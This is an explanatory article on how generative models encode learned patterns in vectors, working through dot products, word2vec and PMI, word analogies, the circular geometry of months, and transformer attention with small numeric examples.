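# Embeddings and Vector Representations in Generative Models: How Learned Patterns Are Encoded

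## What an embedding is and what people mean by learned patterns

Generative models are programs that produce text, images or other media after training on large collections of examples. They include the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and the image models that draw a picture from a written description. Both kinds turn each piece of their input into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and then do arithmetic on vectors to produce an output. An embedding is a vector that a model has learned to assign to an item such as a word, an image or a sentence. Items that play similar roles in the training data tend to get vectors that lie close together.

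An older name for an embedding is "distributed representation". Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, contrasted it with a local representation, where one unit of the network stands for one concept. In a distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit belongs to many such patterns. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) tentatively traces the idea in neural networks to Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), and in language models to work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2000.

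### Comparing two vectors

A list of two numbers describes a point on a sheet of paper or, equivalently, an arrow from the origin to that point. Three numbers describe a point in a room. Longer lists work the same way, though people cannot picture the points they describe.

Google's *Embeddings*, a lesson for programmers, places dishes on two axes, one for how much a dish resembles a sandwich and one for how much it resembles a dessert. Apple strudel sits at (0.5, 0.3) and a hot dog at (0.2, −0.5). Suppose shawarma sits at (0.7, −0.5), further along the sandwich axis. The dot product of two vectors comes from multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results:

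- hot dog and shawarma: 0.2 × 0.7 + (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.14 + 0.25 = 0.39
- hot dog and strudel: 0.2 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × 0.3 = 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05

A positive dot product means the two arrows point in broadly the same direction, zero means they are at right angles, and a negative one means they point away from each other. The result also depends on the arrows' lengths. Doubling both of shawarma's numbers would double its dot product with the hot dog, to 0.78, without changing the direction of its arrow.

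Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both arrows. By the Pythagorean theorem, the lengths are √(0.04 + 0.25) ≈ 0.54 for the hot dog, √(0.49 + 0.25) ≈ 0.86 for shawarma and √(0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 0.58 for strudel. The cosine similarity of the hot dog and shawarma is therefore 0.39 / (0.54 × 0.86), or about 0.84, while that of the hot dog and strudel is about −0.16. Cosine similarity ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite), so on these axes a hot dog is close to shawarma in direction and nearly perpendicular to strudel.

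Real models use far more than two numbers. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) examines seven language models with publicly available weights, and their internal vectors have between 1,600 and 5,376 entries.

### Tokens and the tables that hold their vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which it processes as single units. A token can be a whole word, but it is often a fragment. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) gives "guit" and "ar" as examples. Every token has an ID number in the model's fixed vocabulary. The models listed in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) have vocabularies ranging from 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 to 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

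The ID carries no information about meaning, so tokens 4,001 and 4,002 may be unrelated. It is only a row number in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector per token. In Pythia-70m, a small research model, the table has 50,304 rows of 512 numbers each, or about 25.8 million numbers, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). A second table of the same size, the unembedding, sits at the output end of the model, and together the two account for most of the model's 70 million numbers. The share is smaller in bigger models because vocabularies hardly grow with the model. *TokEval* (2026) describes a model of 1.27 billion numbers in which the input and output tables take 197 million each. GLM-5.4, released in November 2026 and among the largest current models, has about 750 billion numbers and a vocabulary of roughly 155,000, according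 to *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

A stack of layers sits between the two tables. In each layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, and a second step transforms the vector at each position separately (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). The same paper notes that the vocabulary fills only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. A "soft token" is any vector fed in place of a row from the input table, whether or not it matches a word, and the model can process it like any other.

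At the end, the model scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of its final vector with that token's vector in the unembedding. The softmax function then raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. The program draws the next token from those probabilities.

### Weights and activations

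The numbers in the two tables and inside the layers are weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. An activation is a vector that the model computes while it processes a particular input. The row for "bank" in the embedding table is the same in every sentence, but the activations at the position of "bank" differ between a sentence about a river and a sentence about a loan. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) counts memory for weights and activations separately even at the embedding step, where the table needs memory for every token in the vocabulary and its output needs memory only for the tokens in the text. For a ten-token sentence in Pythia-70m, that output is 5,120 numbers, copied from a table of 25.8 million.

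In 1989 Hinton described the division as between long-term knowledge, which a network holds in its connections and their weights, and short-term knowledge, which it normally holds in the momentary states of its units. *Perspectives in Memory Research*, from the same period, distinguishes representing information, which a network does in patterns of activity, from storing it, which a network does in weights. Current writing uses "representations" more loosely for both, which is reasonable because both kinds of vector stand for something. The embedding row for "bank" stands for the token in general, while the activation stands for the token as it occurs in a particular passage, including whatever the model has computed about the surrounding text.

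The difference between weights and activations affects how widely a finding applies. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied embedding tables partly because they consist of weights, so any relation between two rows holds whatever text the model reads. Researchers who find a relation between activations have initially shown it only for the inputs they tested.

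Vectors turn up in five main places in generative models:

| Vectors | Where they occur | Weights or computed per input |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | Table at the entrance of a language model, one row per token | Weights |
| Activations | Every layer, at every token position | Computed |
| Unembedding | Table at the exit, used to score each possible next token | Weights |
| The prompt's vectors in an image model | Output of the network that reads the written description; they guide the network that makes the picture | Computed |
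| Latents | Compressed array of numbers in which many image models work instead of pixels | Computed |

### The two training tasks

Language models learn by predicting the next token. The model reads the first part of a passage and gives a probability to every token that might follow. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". If the passage continues with "right", the usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "right". A probability of 0.1 yields an error of 2.3, a probability of 0.5 yields 0.7, and a probability of 1 yields zero. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The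 model makes a prediction like this at every position in the training text, which for Meta's Llama 3 came to 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). The embedding table starts with random values, which training adjusts along with all the other weights.

Many image models, called diffusion models, learn by removing noise instead. The training program takes a picture, adds random noise of a chosen strength to every pixel, and passes the result to a network, the denoiser, together with the caption and the noise strength. The denoiser estimates the clean picture. If a pixel had a brightness of 0.8, the noise changed it to 0.5, and the denoiser estimates 0.7, the squared error for that pixel is 0.01. Training lowers the average of this error over all pixels, again by backpropagation. (Some systems estimate the noise itself,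 which is equivalent because subtracting the noise leaves the picture.) Light noise leaves most of the picture visible, but when the noise is heavy, the denoiser has to rely mostly on the caption and whatever the weights encode about pictures in general. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser many times, removing a little noise at each step. Models that work on latents apply the same process to the compressed array, and a separate network turns the final result into pixels.

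### Dimensions without assigned meanings

In Google's food example a person chose the axes, but in a generative model no programmer decides that the 312th number of a token's vector should record whether the token names an animal. Training adjusts the vectors only to reduce prediction error. Two tokens end up with similar vectors when treating them similarly lowers that error, as happens with words that appear in similar contexts in the training text. A different task would produce a different arrangement. Google notes that "cereal" and "breakfast sausage" would probably be close together in a model that suggests dishes by time of day, but far apart in one that separates vegetarian food from the rest.

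Hinton's 1986 experiment is small enough to follow in full. He drew up two family trees of the same shape, one with twelve English people and one with twelve Italians, and wrote them out as 104 facts, each made up of a person, a relationship and a second person. The network received the first two parts and had to produce the third. The input represented each person by one active unit out of 24, so no two people were more alike in the input than any other two. But the network had to pass each person through a group of only six units, so in effect it had to find a six-number embedding for everyone. It trained on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times.

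Afterwards Hinton looked at what the six numbers encoded. One distinguished the English from the Italians. Another encoded the person's generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input contained none of this information. Hinton was surprised at first that none of the six numbers encoded sex. His likely explanation was that words such as "aunt" or "father" already determine the sex of the person in the answer, so knowing the first person's sex didn't help with the task. The vectors encoded what reduced the error, so they could omit even a property as obvious as sex.

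Large models are harder to interpret because their individual dimensions seldom correspond to anything that has a name, so researchers more often look for meaning along directions that combine many dimensions. Kozlowski and colleagues did this with the embedding tables of Google's Gemma 3 models. For a scale such as kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted the vector of one word from that of its opposite, scaled the differences to equal length and averaged them to get a direction. They then computed the cosine similarity of 301 words with 28 such directions and compared the values with ratings of the same words by people in the United States. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. This is only partial agreement with human judgement, but nobody had trained the models specifically to place words on these scales.

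### Three claims inside the word "patterns"

The usual way to sum all this up for the public is that generative models "learn patterns" from their training data. Most people do not yet think of it that way. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports that 28% picked the reply that it guesses the next words from patterns it learned, while 45% thought that it looks up the exact answer in a database. The phrase therefore often serves as a correction, and a correction can carry more than one message. This one bundles three claims:

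1. Training leaves regularities in the weights that come from many examples together. The evidence that bears on this is whether the arrangement of the vectors follows the statistics of the training data as a whole, and whether a model copes with cases it never met.
2. The model holds no copies of single examples. Here the relevant evidence is what researchers recover when they try to get particular training texts or images back out of a model.
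3. The regularities are only surface associations, a record of which words or pixels tend to go together. Experiments that look inside models for procedures, or for an internal picture of the situation a text describes, and then alter what they find to see whether the output changes, can count for or against this.

People who use the phrase do not always mean all three claims. OpenAI explicitly makes the first two, saying that training adjusts the weights to reflect patterns and that the models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". Companies have reasons to care about that wording, since it also matters in court. In an earlier post, *Our approach to data and AI* (2024), OpenAI called the models "learning machines, not databases" but conceded that a model may on rare occasions repeat expressive content, most likely content that appears often in the training data.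 Neither text makes the third claim, and the 2024 post leans against it by describing training as a search for an equation that captures the relationships among words "and the underlying process that produced them". The third claim is closer to explicit in phrases like "statistical pattern-matching", which *How do people think AI works?* uses for what chatbots do.

One of these claims can also be true while another is false, and Hinton's small network hints at how. After training, it correctly answered all 100 of the facts it had seen. That alone does not show whether it stored them one by one or derived them from nationality, generation and branch, because family facts are short and regular enough to be reconstructed from rules. Long passages of prose cannot be reconstructed this way, so near-exact copies of them are much better evidence about storage than correct answers are. Hinton also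 tested the network on four facts he had held back, and it got all four right in one run and three in another. This was a very small test, but simple association between inputs and outputs would have favored wrong answers, because in training the person in each question had appeared with other answers and never with the correct one.

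## How word co-occurrence becomes distance and direction

Training arranges a model's vectors through many small corrections. The resulting arrangement is easiest to work out for word2vec, a program Google researchers released in 2013. Word2vec has no layers between its two tables of vectors and learns only from which words occur near each other, so researchers can derive the final arrangement from counts of word pairs.

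The idea behind it is older than word2vec. According to the distributional hypothesis, words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. The linguist J. R. Firth gave it its best-known form in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, credit it to another linguist, Zellig Harris. Someone who has never met the word "rooibos" can guess from "a pot of rooibos" and "rooibos with milk" that it is a drink like tea. (Whether a program that tracks such company thereby grasps meaning is a separate dispute.)

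### Real pairs and made-up pairs

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes skip-gram with negative sampling, the version of word2vec that became popular. Each word has a word vector, used when it is the center word, and a context vector, used when it is a neighbor. The program takes each word in the text in turn as the center and pairs it with the words in a small window on either side. From "she poured coffee into a cup" it takes pairs such as coffee–poured and coffee–cup.

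In its basic form, skip-gram predicts each neighbor with a softmax over the whole vocabulary, as language models do at their last step. This requires scoring every word, which is impractical for vocabularies of a hundred thousand to ten million words. Negative sampling instead trains the model to distinguish word pairs found in the text from pairs the program made up. For every real pair, the program makes *k* false ones by keeping the center word and drawing neighbors at random. Mikolov and colleagues recommend a *k* of 5 to 20 for small collections of text and 2 to 5 for large ones.

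The score of a pair, *x*, is the dot product of the center's word vector and the neighbor's context vector. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns it into a probability that the pair is real. A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 2.3 gives 0.91 and a score of −2.3 gives 0.09. For each real pair, training tries to raise

log σ(x of the real pair) + the sum of log σ(−x) over the *k* false pairs.

After a real pair such as coffee–cup, the program adds a small multiple of cup's context vector to coffee's word vector, in proportion to 1 − σ(x), the amount by which the predicted probability fell short of 1. After a false pair, it subtracts a small multiple of the neighbor's context vector, in proportion to σ(x). It updates the context vectors in the same way. These corrections turn the vectors of real pairs toward each other and those of false pairs apart, and they shrink as the predictions improve.

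Words like "the" occur near almost every other word, so pairs that include them carry little information. Mikolov and colleagues skip each occurrence of a frequent word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where *f* is the word's share of the text and *t* is about 0.00001. A word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. In one of their tests, skipping frequent words cut the training time from 38 minutes to 14 and left accuracy about the same.

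### The point where the corrections balance

Levy and Goldberg calculated where the pulls and pushes cancel out. Invented figures can illustrate the calculation. Suppose that "coffee" is the center of 1% of all pairs and "cup" is the neighbor in 2%. If the two were unrelated, they would form 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of all pairs, or 200 in a million. Suppose they actually form 2,000 in a million. The ratio of actual to expected pairs is 10, and its natural logarithm, 2.30, is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair. If "glacier" is the neighbor in 0.5% of all pairs, chance would put it next to "coffee" 50 times in a million. If it appears there only 5 times in a million, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is −2.30.

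With one false pair for every real one, coffee–cup appears about 2,000 times as a real pair and 200 times as a false one. The best probability the program can assign it is 2,000 / 2,200, or 0.91, which requires a dot product of 2.30. For coffee–glacier, the best probability is 5 / 55, or 0.09, which requires a dot product of −2.30. Each dot product equals the pair's PMI. With *k* = 5, there are 1,000 false coffee–cup pairs instead of 200, so the best probability falls to 0.67 and the dot product falls to 0.69, which is 2.30 minus the logarithm of 5.

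The general result takes two lines. If a pair occurs *n* times and chance would produce it *m* times, the corrections cancel when n(1 − σ(x)) = k·m·σ(x). Since σ(x) / (1 − σ(x)) equals e^x, this means that e^x = n / (k·m), and so

x = PMI − log k.

If all the vectors in the example had a length of 2, then with *k* = 1, coffee's word vector would be at an angle of about 55 degrees to cup's context vector and about 125 degrees to glacier's. A larger *k* lowers every dot product by the same amount, so the pairs stay in the same order.

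"Coffee" and "tea" end up close together because they occur with similar words. Both have a high PMI with "cup", "milk" and "kettle" and a low one with "glacier", so their word vectors must have nearly the same dot products with the same context vectors. If those context vectors point in enough different directions, the two word vectors must be close together. This would happen even if no sentence contained both words. Levy and Goldberg considered this intuitive, though they knew of no formal proof that word2vec brings similar words together.

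The dot products can all reach their best values only if the vectors have enough dimensions, and in practice they have far too few. In Levy and Goldberg's tests on Wikipedia, the vocabulary had 189,533 words, so a table of all pairs has about 36 billion cells. Two sets of 500-dimensional vectors for that vocabulary contain about 190 million numbers. With *k* = 5, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the training objective by 39% at 100 dimensions and by 7% at 1,000. Vectors with so few dimensions can fit the table well only by capturing what many cells have in common, and frequent pairs affect the fit more than rare ones.

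For word2vec, the first claim about learned patterns follows from the mathematics. The second largely does too, because the objective depends only on how often each pair of words occurs. Two collections of text with the same pair counts have the same best vectors, even if their sentences differ, so the vectors cannot store a passage of prose. This argument does not apply to language models, because they process words in order.

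### Why "king − man + woman" lands near "queen"

PMI also explains why a direction can stand for a relation. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, presented a Stanford rival to word2vec that fits vectors to a table of counts instead of going through the text pair by pair. Qi, Bagheri and colleagues (2024), in *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings*, describe both methods as ways of compressing a PMI table, with different constants added to its entries. Pennington and colleagues started from the words "ice" and "steam" in a text of six billion tokens, and compared how often other words occur near each:

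| Context word | Probability near "ice" | Probability near "steam" | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 0.00019 | 0.000022 | 8.9 | 2.19 |
| gas | 0.000066 | 0.00078 | 0.085 | −2.47 |
| water | 0.0030 | 0.0022 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| fashion | 0.000017 | 0.000018 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

The ratios show which context words distinguish "ice" from "steam". "Water" is common near both and "fashion" is rare near both, so their ratios are close to 1. Because logarithms turn division into subtraction, GloVe trains the vectors so that the "ice" vector minus the "steam" vector has a dot product with each context vector close to the value in the last column. The arrow from "steam" to "ice" then points toward the contexts of solids and away from those of gases, and is almost perpendicular to the vector for "fashion".

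*On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) makes the same argument for kings and queens. For most context words, the ratio of the word's frequency near "man" to its frequency near "woman" is about the same as the ratio for "king" and "queen". If "he" is four times as common near "man" as near "woman", it may also be about four times as common near "king" as near "queen". "Throne" is much more common near the royal words than near the other two, but it is about equally common near the male and female words in each pair, so both of its ratios are close to 1. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into differences, so man − woman and king − queen have nearly the same dot product with almost every context vector. The two differences are therefore nearly the same vector, and rearranging the terms gives king − man + woman ≈ queen.

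The match is only approximate. *Analogies Explained* (2019) splits the gap into three errors. One is the difference between the words likely to appear near "man" and "queen" together and those likely to appear near "king" and "woman" together. The other two come from statistical dependence between the words within each pair. In the paper's worked example, the total error is smaller for "queen" than for any other candidate. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) instead bases its conditions for an analogy to hold on one quantity, the PMI of a pair plus the logarithm of its joint probability, and finds that the value of this quantity differs between kinds of analogy.

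Adding two word vectors can combine their meanings for a related reason. Mikolov and colleagues found that the sum of "Russia" and "river" lay close to "Volga River", which they had treated as a single word. Word vectors relate to the logarithms of context probabilities, so adding two vectors roughly multiplies the probabilities. The product is high for words that are likely to appear near both "Russia" and "river".

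The published success rates depend heavily on the test. Mikolov and colleagues excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers. This raises scores a great deal, because king − man + woman often stays close to "king". With the same rule, GloVe answered 75% of 19,544 questions correctly. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, pointed out that this test covered only 15 relations, and that more than half of its questions about meaning concerned countries and their capitals. They built a broader test, BATS, with 99,200 questions on 40 relations. Their own GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the old test and 28.5% on BATS.

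Accuracy varied widely between relations, and the king and queen example, though real, is far from typical of how word vectors encode them. Gladkova and colleagues also compressed a PMI table directly, and the best resulting vectors answered 77% of the questions on capitals and 71% of those on regular plurals correctly. They got only 25% right for male and female forms such as actor and actress, the type of relation in the king and queen example, and 0% for animals and their shelters, such as fox and den. A typical mistake was to complete "cherry is to red as potato is to" with "potatoes". Gladkova and colleagues could not tell whether the vectors lacked the failed relations or encoded them in some way that subtraction doesn't recover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the drop that a finding of this kind holds only for a particular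 model, test and relation.

Differences between vectors also encode social stereotypes, because the training objective does not distinguish them from other regularities in the text. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases*, measured how much closer the GloVe vectors of various occupations were to female words than to male ones. This difference had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women among American workers in those occupations. They also found a racial bias, in which names typical of white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names typical of Black Americans.

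### Why months form a circle

A single direction suits a contrast with two sides, like male and female. Months and years form continuous sequences, and their vectors form more complex shapes, which earlier work had found inside language models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives these shapes from co-occurrence alone.

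They start from a table with a row and a column for every word. Its entries measure how far each pair departs from chance:

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

This measure is almost identical to PMI for weak associations, but it keeps strong ones between −2 and 2, which makes the table easier to approximate. The value for coffee–cup, for example, is 1.64 instead of 2.30.

An eigenvector of this table is a list with one number per word that, when multiplied by the table, comes back as the same list times a constant, its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector is one pattern of association across the vocabulary, and the size of its eigenvalue measures how much of the table that pattern accounts for. Karkada and other colleagues had shown in 2025 that word2vec training approximately finds the leading eigenvectors. A word's first coordinate is its entry in the first eigenvector times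 the square root of the size of that eigenvalue, its second coordinate comes from the second eigenvector, and so on until the dimensions run out. (Word2vec can rotate the whole arrangement, but that changes no distances or angles.)

The four seasons make an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.4 with the seasons before and after it, and 0 with the opposite season. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the eigenvectors are:

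- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.8
- (1, 0, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 1
- (0, 1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 1
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2

The first eigenvector gives every season the same number, so it does not separate them. The second and third put winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), which are four points on a circle in calendar order. The input contained only associations between pairs of seasons, but the main patterns had to form a circle because those associations depended only on how far apart two seasons are. The last eigenvector adds a weaker third coordinate that raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn.

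The same happens with the twelve months. In Wikipedia, how strongly two months co-occur depends mostly on the number of months between them, counting around the year, so moving every month forward by one would leave the co-occurrence table almost unchanged. The eigenvectors of such a table are pairs of sine and cosine waves. One pair rises and falls once a year, another twice a year, and so on. Co-occurrence falls off smoothly as the interval grows, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The once-a-year pair forms the circle, and the twice-a-year pair bends it into a saddle shape, like a Pringles chip.

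Years do not wrap around, so their curve stays open. The slowest wave separates early years from late ones, and the next separates the middle of the period from both ends. Together these two waves trace a horseshoe. Faster waves add ripples that help tell neighboring years apart. Karkada and colleagues trained a linear probe on the vectors of 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and tested it on the others. Its date estimates became more precise as it used more waves, but it began to fit noise when there were nearly as many waves as training years. The curves also have kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years do not fit the pattern of the other years.

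The word vectors in these experiments came from 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Karkada and colleagues then compared the predicted shapes with activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, after prompts such as "The month of the year is January". They found the same circle of months and the same rippled curve of years. For the 48 contiguous US states, the main directions varied slowly across the map, as they would if co-occurrence depended only on distance. The proofs cover only word vectors, so the agreement with Gemma is an empirical observation, and it does not establish whether Gemma uses the circle to calculate with months.

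In word2vec, "May" is an exception and lies off the circle of months because a single vector has to represent both the month and the verb. In Gemma, "May" alone is also off the circle, but after a prompt that makes clear it is a month, its activation moves toward the correct position over successive layers.

### What survives when the months never meet

In their most informative experiment, Karkada and colleagues removed the direct evidence of how often months occur together. They set every entry for a pair of months in the co-occurrence table to zero, as though months occurred near each other only as often as chance predicts. (The paper's summary describes this as removing all sentences with two months, but the published test changed the table, not the text.) They then built 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months again formed a circle in the correct order,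 and the dot products between their vectors were close to the entries' original values.

The information came from other words, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable, the time of year. Each seasonal word has a peak date and becomes rarer away from it. When they average over the whole year, the PMI of any two seasonal words depends only on the time between their peaks. This produces the same waves as before, now across every seasonal word in the vocabulary. The eigenvalues grow with the number of such words, and the experiment altered only 144 entries, too few to disturb the leading patterns.

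Compression is essential because vectors with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce the altered co-occurrence table exactly, including the zeros. Shorter vectors mainly capture patterns that many words share, so they fill in the missing entries from the rest of the table. In another test, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

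Analogies are just as robust. They persist after the removal of the word pairs that exemplify them, such as man–woman and king–queen. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) lists this among the facts that a theory must explain. Its explanation is similar, except that the hidden variables have two values instead of a continuous range.

These results strongly support the claim that regularities come from many examples together, since the regularities appeared even though the most directly relevant examples were missing. They also complicate the third claim, that the regularities are only surface associations. The input was only pair counts, yet the vectors arranged the months by time of year, which explains those counts.

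### Chords and stars

The months form a circle because shifting every month by the same amount leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, which is one kind of symmetry. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extends this argument to other symmetries, meaning other sets of moves that leave co-occurrence unchanged. In each case, the symmetry determines which shapes the vectors can form, and the text determines how large each component is.

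One test uses the 24 major and minor three-note chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Musicians can transpose a chord, which moves all its notes by the same interval, or invert it, which mirrors the notes and turns major into minor. If these moves made no difference to which chords occur together, the 300 entries in the chord table would reduce to 19. A table limited to those 19 values accounted for 82% of the variation in the actual table, and none of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords came close. The theory then predicts two interleaved rings of major and minor chords, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions was 0.98, and it was 0.91 in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences.

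The other new test builds on a finding by Berdnikov and Liokumovich, earlier in 2026, that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues show that the theory predicts a sphere if co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky. Under the same condition, it also predicts weaker components that correspond to the faster waves. The researchers found these components in the predicted order in five of seven models. In the largest, Mistral Large 2, the main component matched the true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the objects.

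This is weaker evidence than the chord result, because Storan and colleagues had no access to the models' training text. They looked for the same structure in astronomy books instead, and found it in four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 tokens. The average similarity there was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. But they had picked these four out of 24 books because co-occurrence in them followed position in the sky. A Wikipedia sample 130 times as large showed no such relation, mainly because most of the names there refer to something other than stars. In simulations, the guides would have needed 32 to 64 times as much text to match the model, an amount that Mistral's training data could plausibly contain.

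Storan and colleagues chose months, chords and stars because the statistics of these words are unusually regular. Most families of words have no obvious symmetry, and the theory doesn't predict their shape.

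## How a language model builds a vector for a word in context

Word2vec gives "bank" a single vector, whether the text is about rivers or loans. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes such a vector as roughly a mixture of the word's senses, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose the financial sense points along (1, 0), the riverside sense points along (0, 1), and 80% of the uses in the training text are financial. The vector for "bank" is then about (0.8, 0.2), which is 14 degrees from the financial sense and 76 degrees from the riverside sense. This vector fits a passage about fishing poorly, and moving it closer to the riverside sense would make it fit a passage about loans less well.

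A transformer, the design behind most current language models, also starts with one stored vector per token, but its layers then adjust that vector to fit the surrounding text. The prompt "The capital of France is" illustrates the steps.

### Tokens and their positions

The program splits the prompt into five tokens and copies the row for each from the embedding table. These rows do not record word order: "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would supply the same three vectors. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, adds a second learned vector that depends only on the position:

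h = E[token] + P[position]

Newer models such as Llama and Qwen leave position out of this sum. Instead, when they compare two positions in the attention step, they first rotate the vectors by an angle that grows with the position. If the angle is 10 degrees per token, tokens three places apart always get an extra 30 degrees between them, wherever they stand in the text. (Real models use many rotation speeds at once.)

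The vector *h* is the beginning of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output.

### Attention

Only attention moves information between positions. The model multiplies the running vector at each position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update position *i*, it compares the query there with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*:

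score(j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here *d* is the number of entries in a query, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a manageable range. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

a = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wᵢvᵢ

Another matrix then converts this sum into a vector with as many entries as the running vector. Each layer contains many attention heads, which do the same calculation in parallel with different matrices.

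In "river bank", suppose the query at "bank" has a score of 2.2 with "river" and 0 with "bank" itself. The weights are then 0.9 and 0.1. If the last matrix turns the values into (−0.5, 1) for "river" and (0, 0) for "bank", attention adds (−0.45, 0.9) to the running vector at "bank". This moves the vector from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.35, 1.1), only 18 degrees from the riverside sense.

Later words cannot have this effect, because these models process text from left to right. In "The bank of the river", the vector at "bank" cannot reflect the word "river", so the model has to combine the two words at "river" or a later position.

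### Feed-forward layers

After attention comes a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote it as f(x·Kᵀ)·V, where *K* and *V* are learned matrices and *x* is the running vector after attention, usually rescaled to a standard size. Written out row by row, it is a sum:

m = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + …

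In the simplest case, *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. A key whose dot product with *x* is 3 therefore adds three times its value vector, and a key whose dot product is −1 adds nothing. These keys and values are weights, whereas those in attention are activations.

Geva and colleagues studied a model with 16 layers and 4,096 key-value pairs in each. For each of 160 keys, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that gave the largest dot products with that key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns among them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the sentence beginnings mostly shared wording, such as "substitutes" as the last word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

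The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues scored tokens directly with each value vector. In the upper layers, the top token matched the word that followed the key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of pairs per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from every individual pair's top token. So the pairs act more like terms in a sum than like entries that the model looks up one at a time. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports the claim that people can interpret the pairs, comparing them with networks trained specifically to split activations into understandable parts.

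The layer adds both results to the residual stream:

new h = old h + a + m

The next layer repeats attention and the feed-forward step with its own weights. Because each step only adds to the running vector, information from an early layer stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

### From the last vector to "Paris"

After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position, here "is". Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, defines a language model by this step. If *u* is a token's vector in the unembedding, then

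P(token) = e^(h · u) / (the sum of e^(h · u) over all tokens)

Suppose the final activation is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| Token | Vector | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | 2×2 + 1×0 = 4 | 54.6 | 0.73 |
| Lyon | (1, 1) | 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 | 20.1 | 0.27 |
| banana | (−1, 0) | 2×(−1) + 1×0 = −2 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

A lead of one point makes Paris *e* times, or about 2.7 times, as likely as Lyon.

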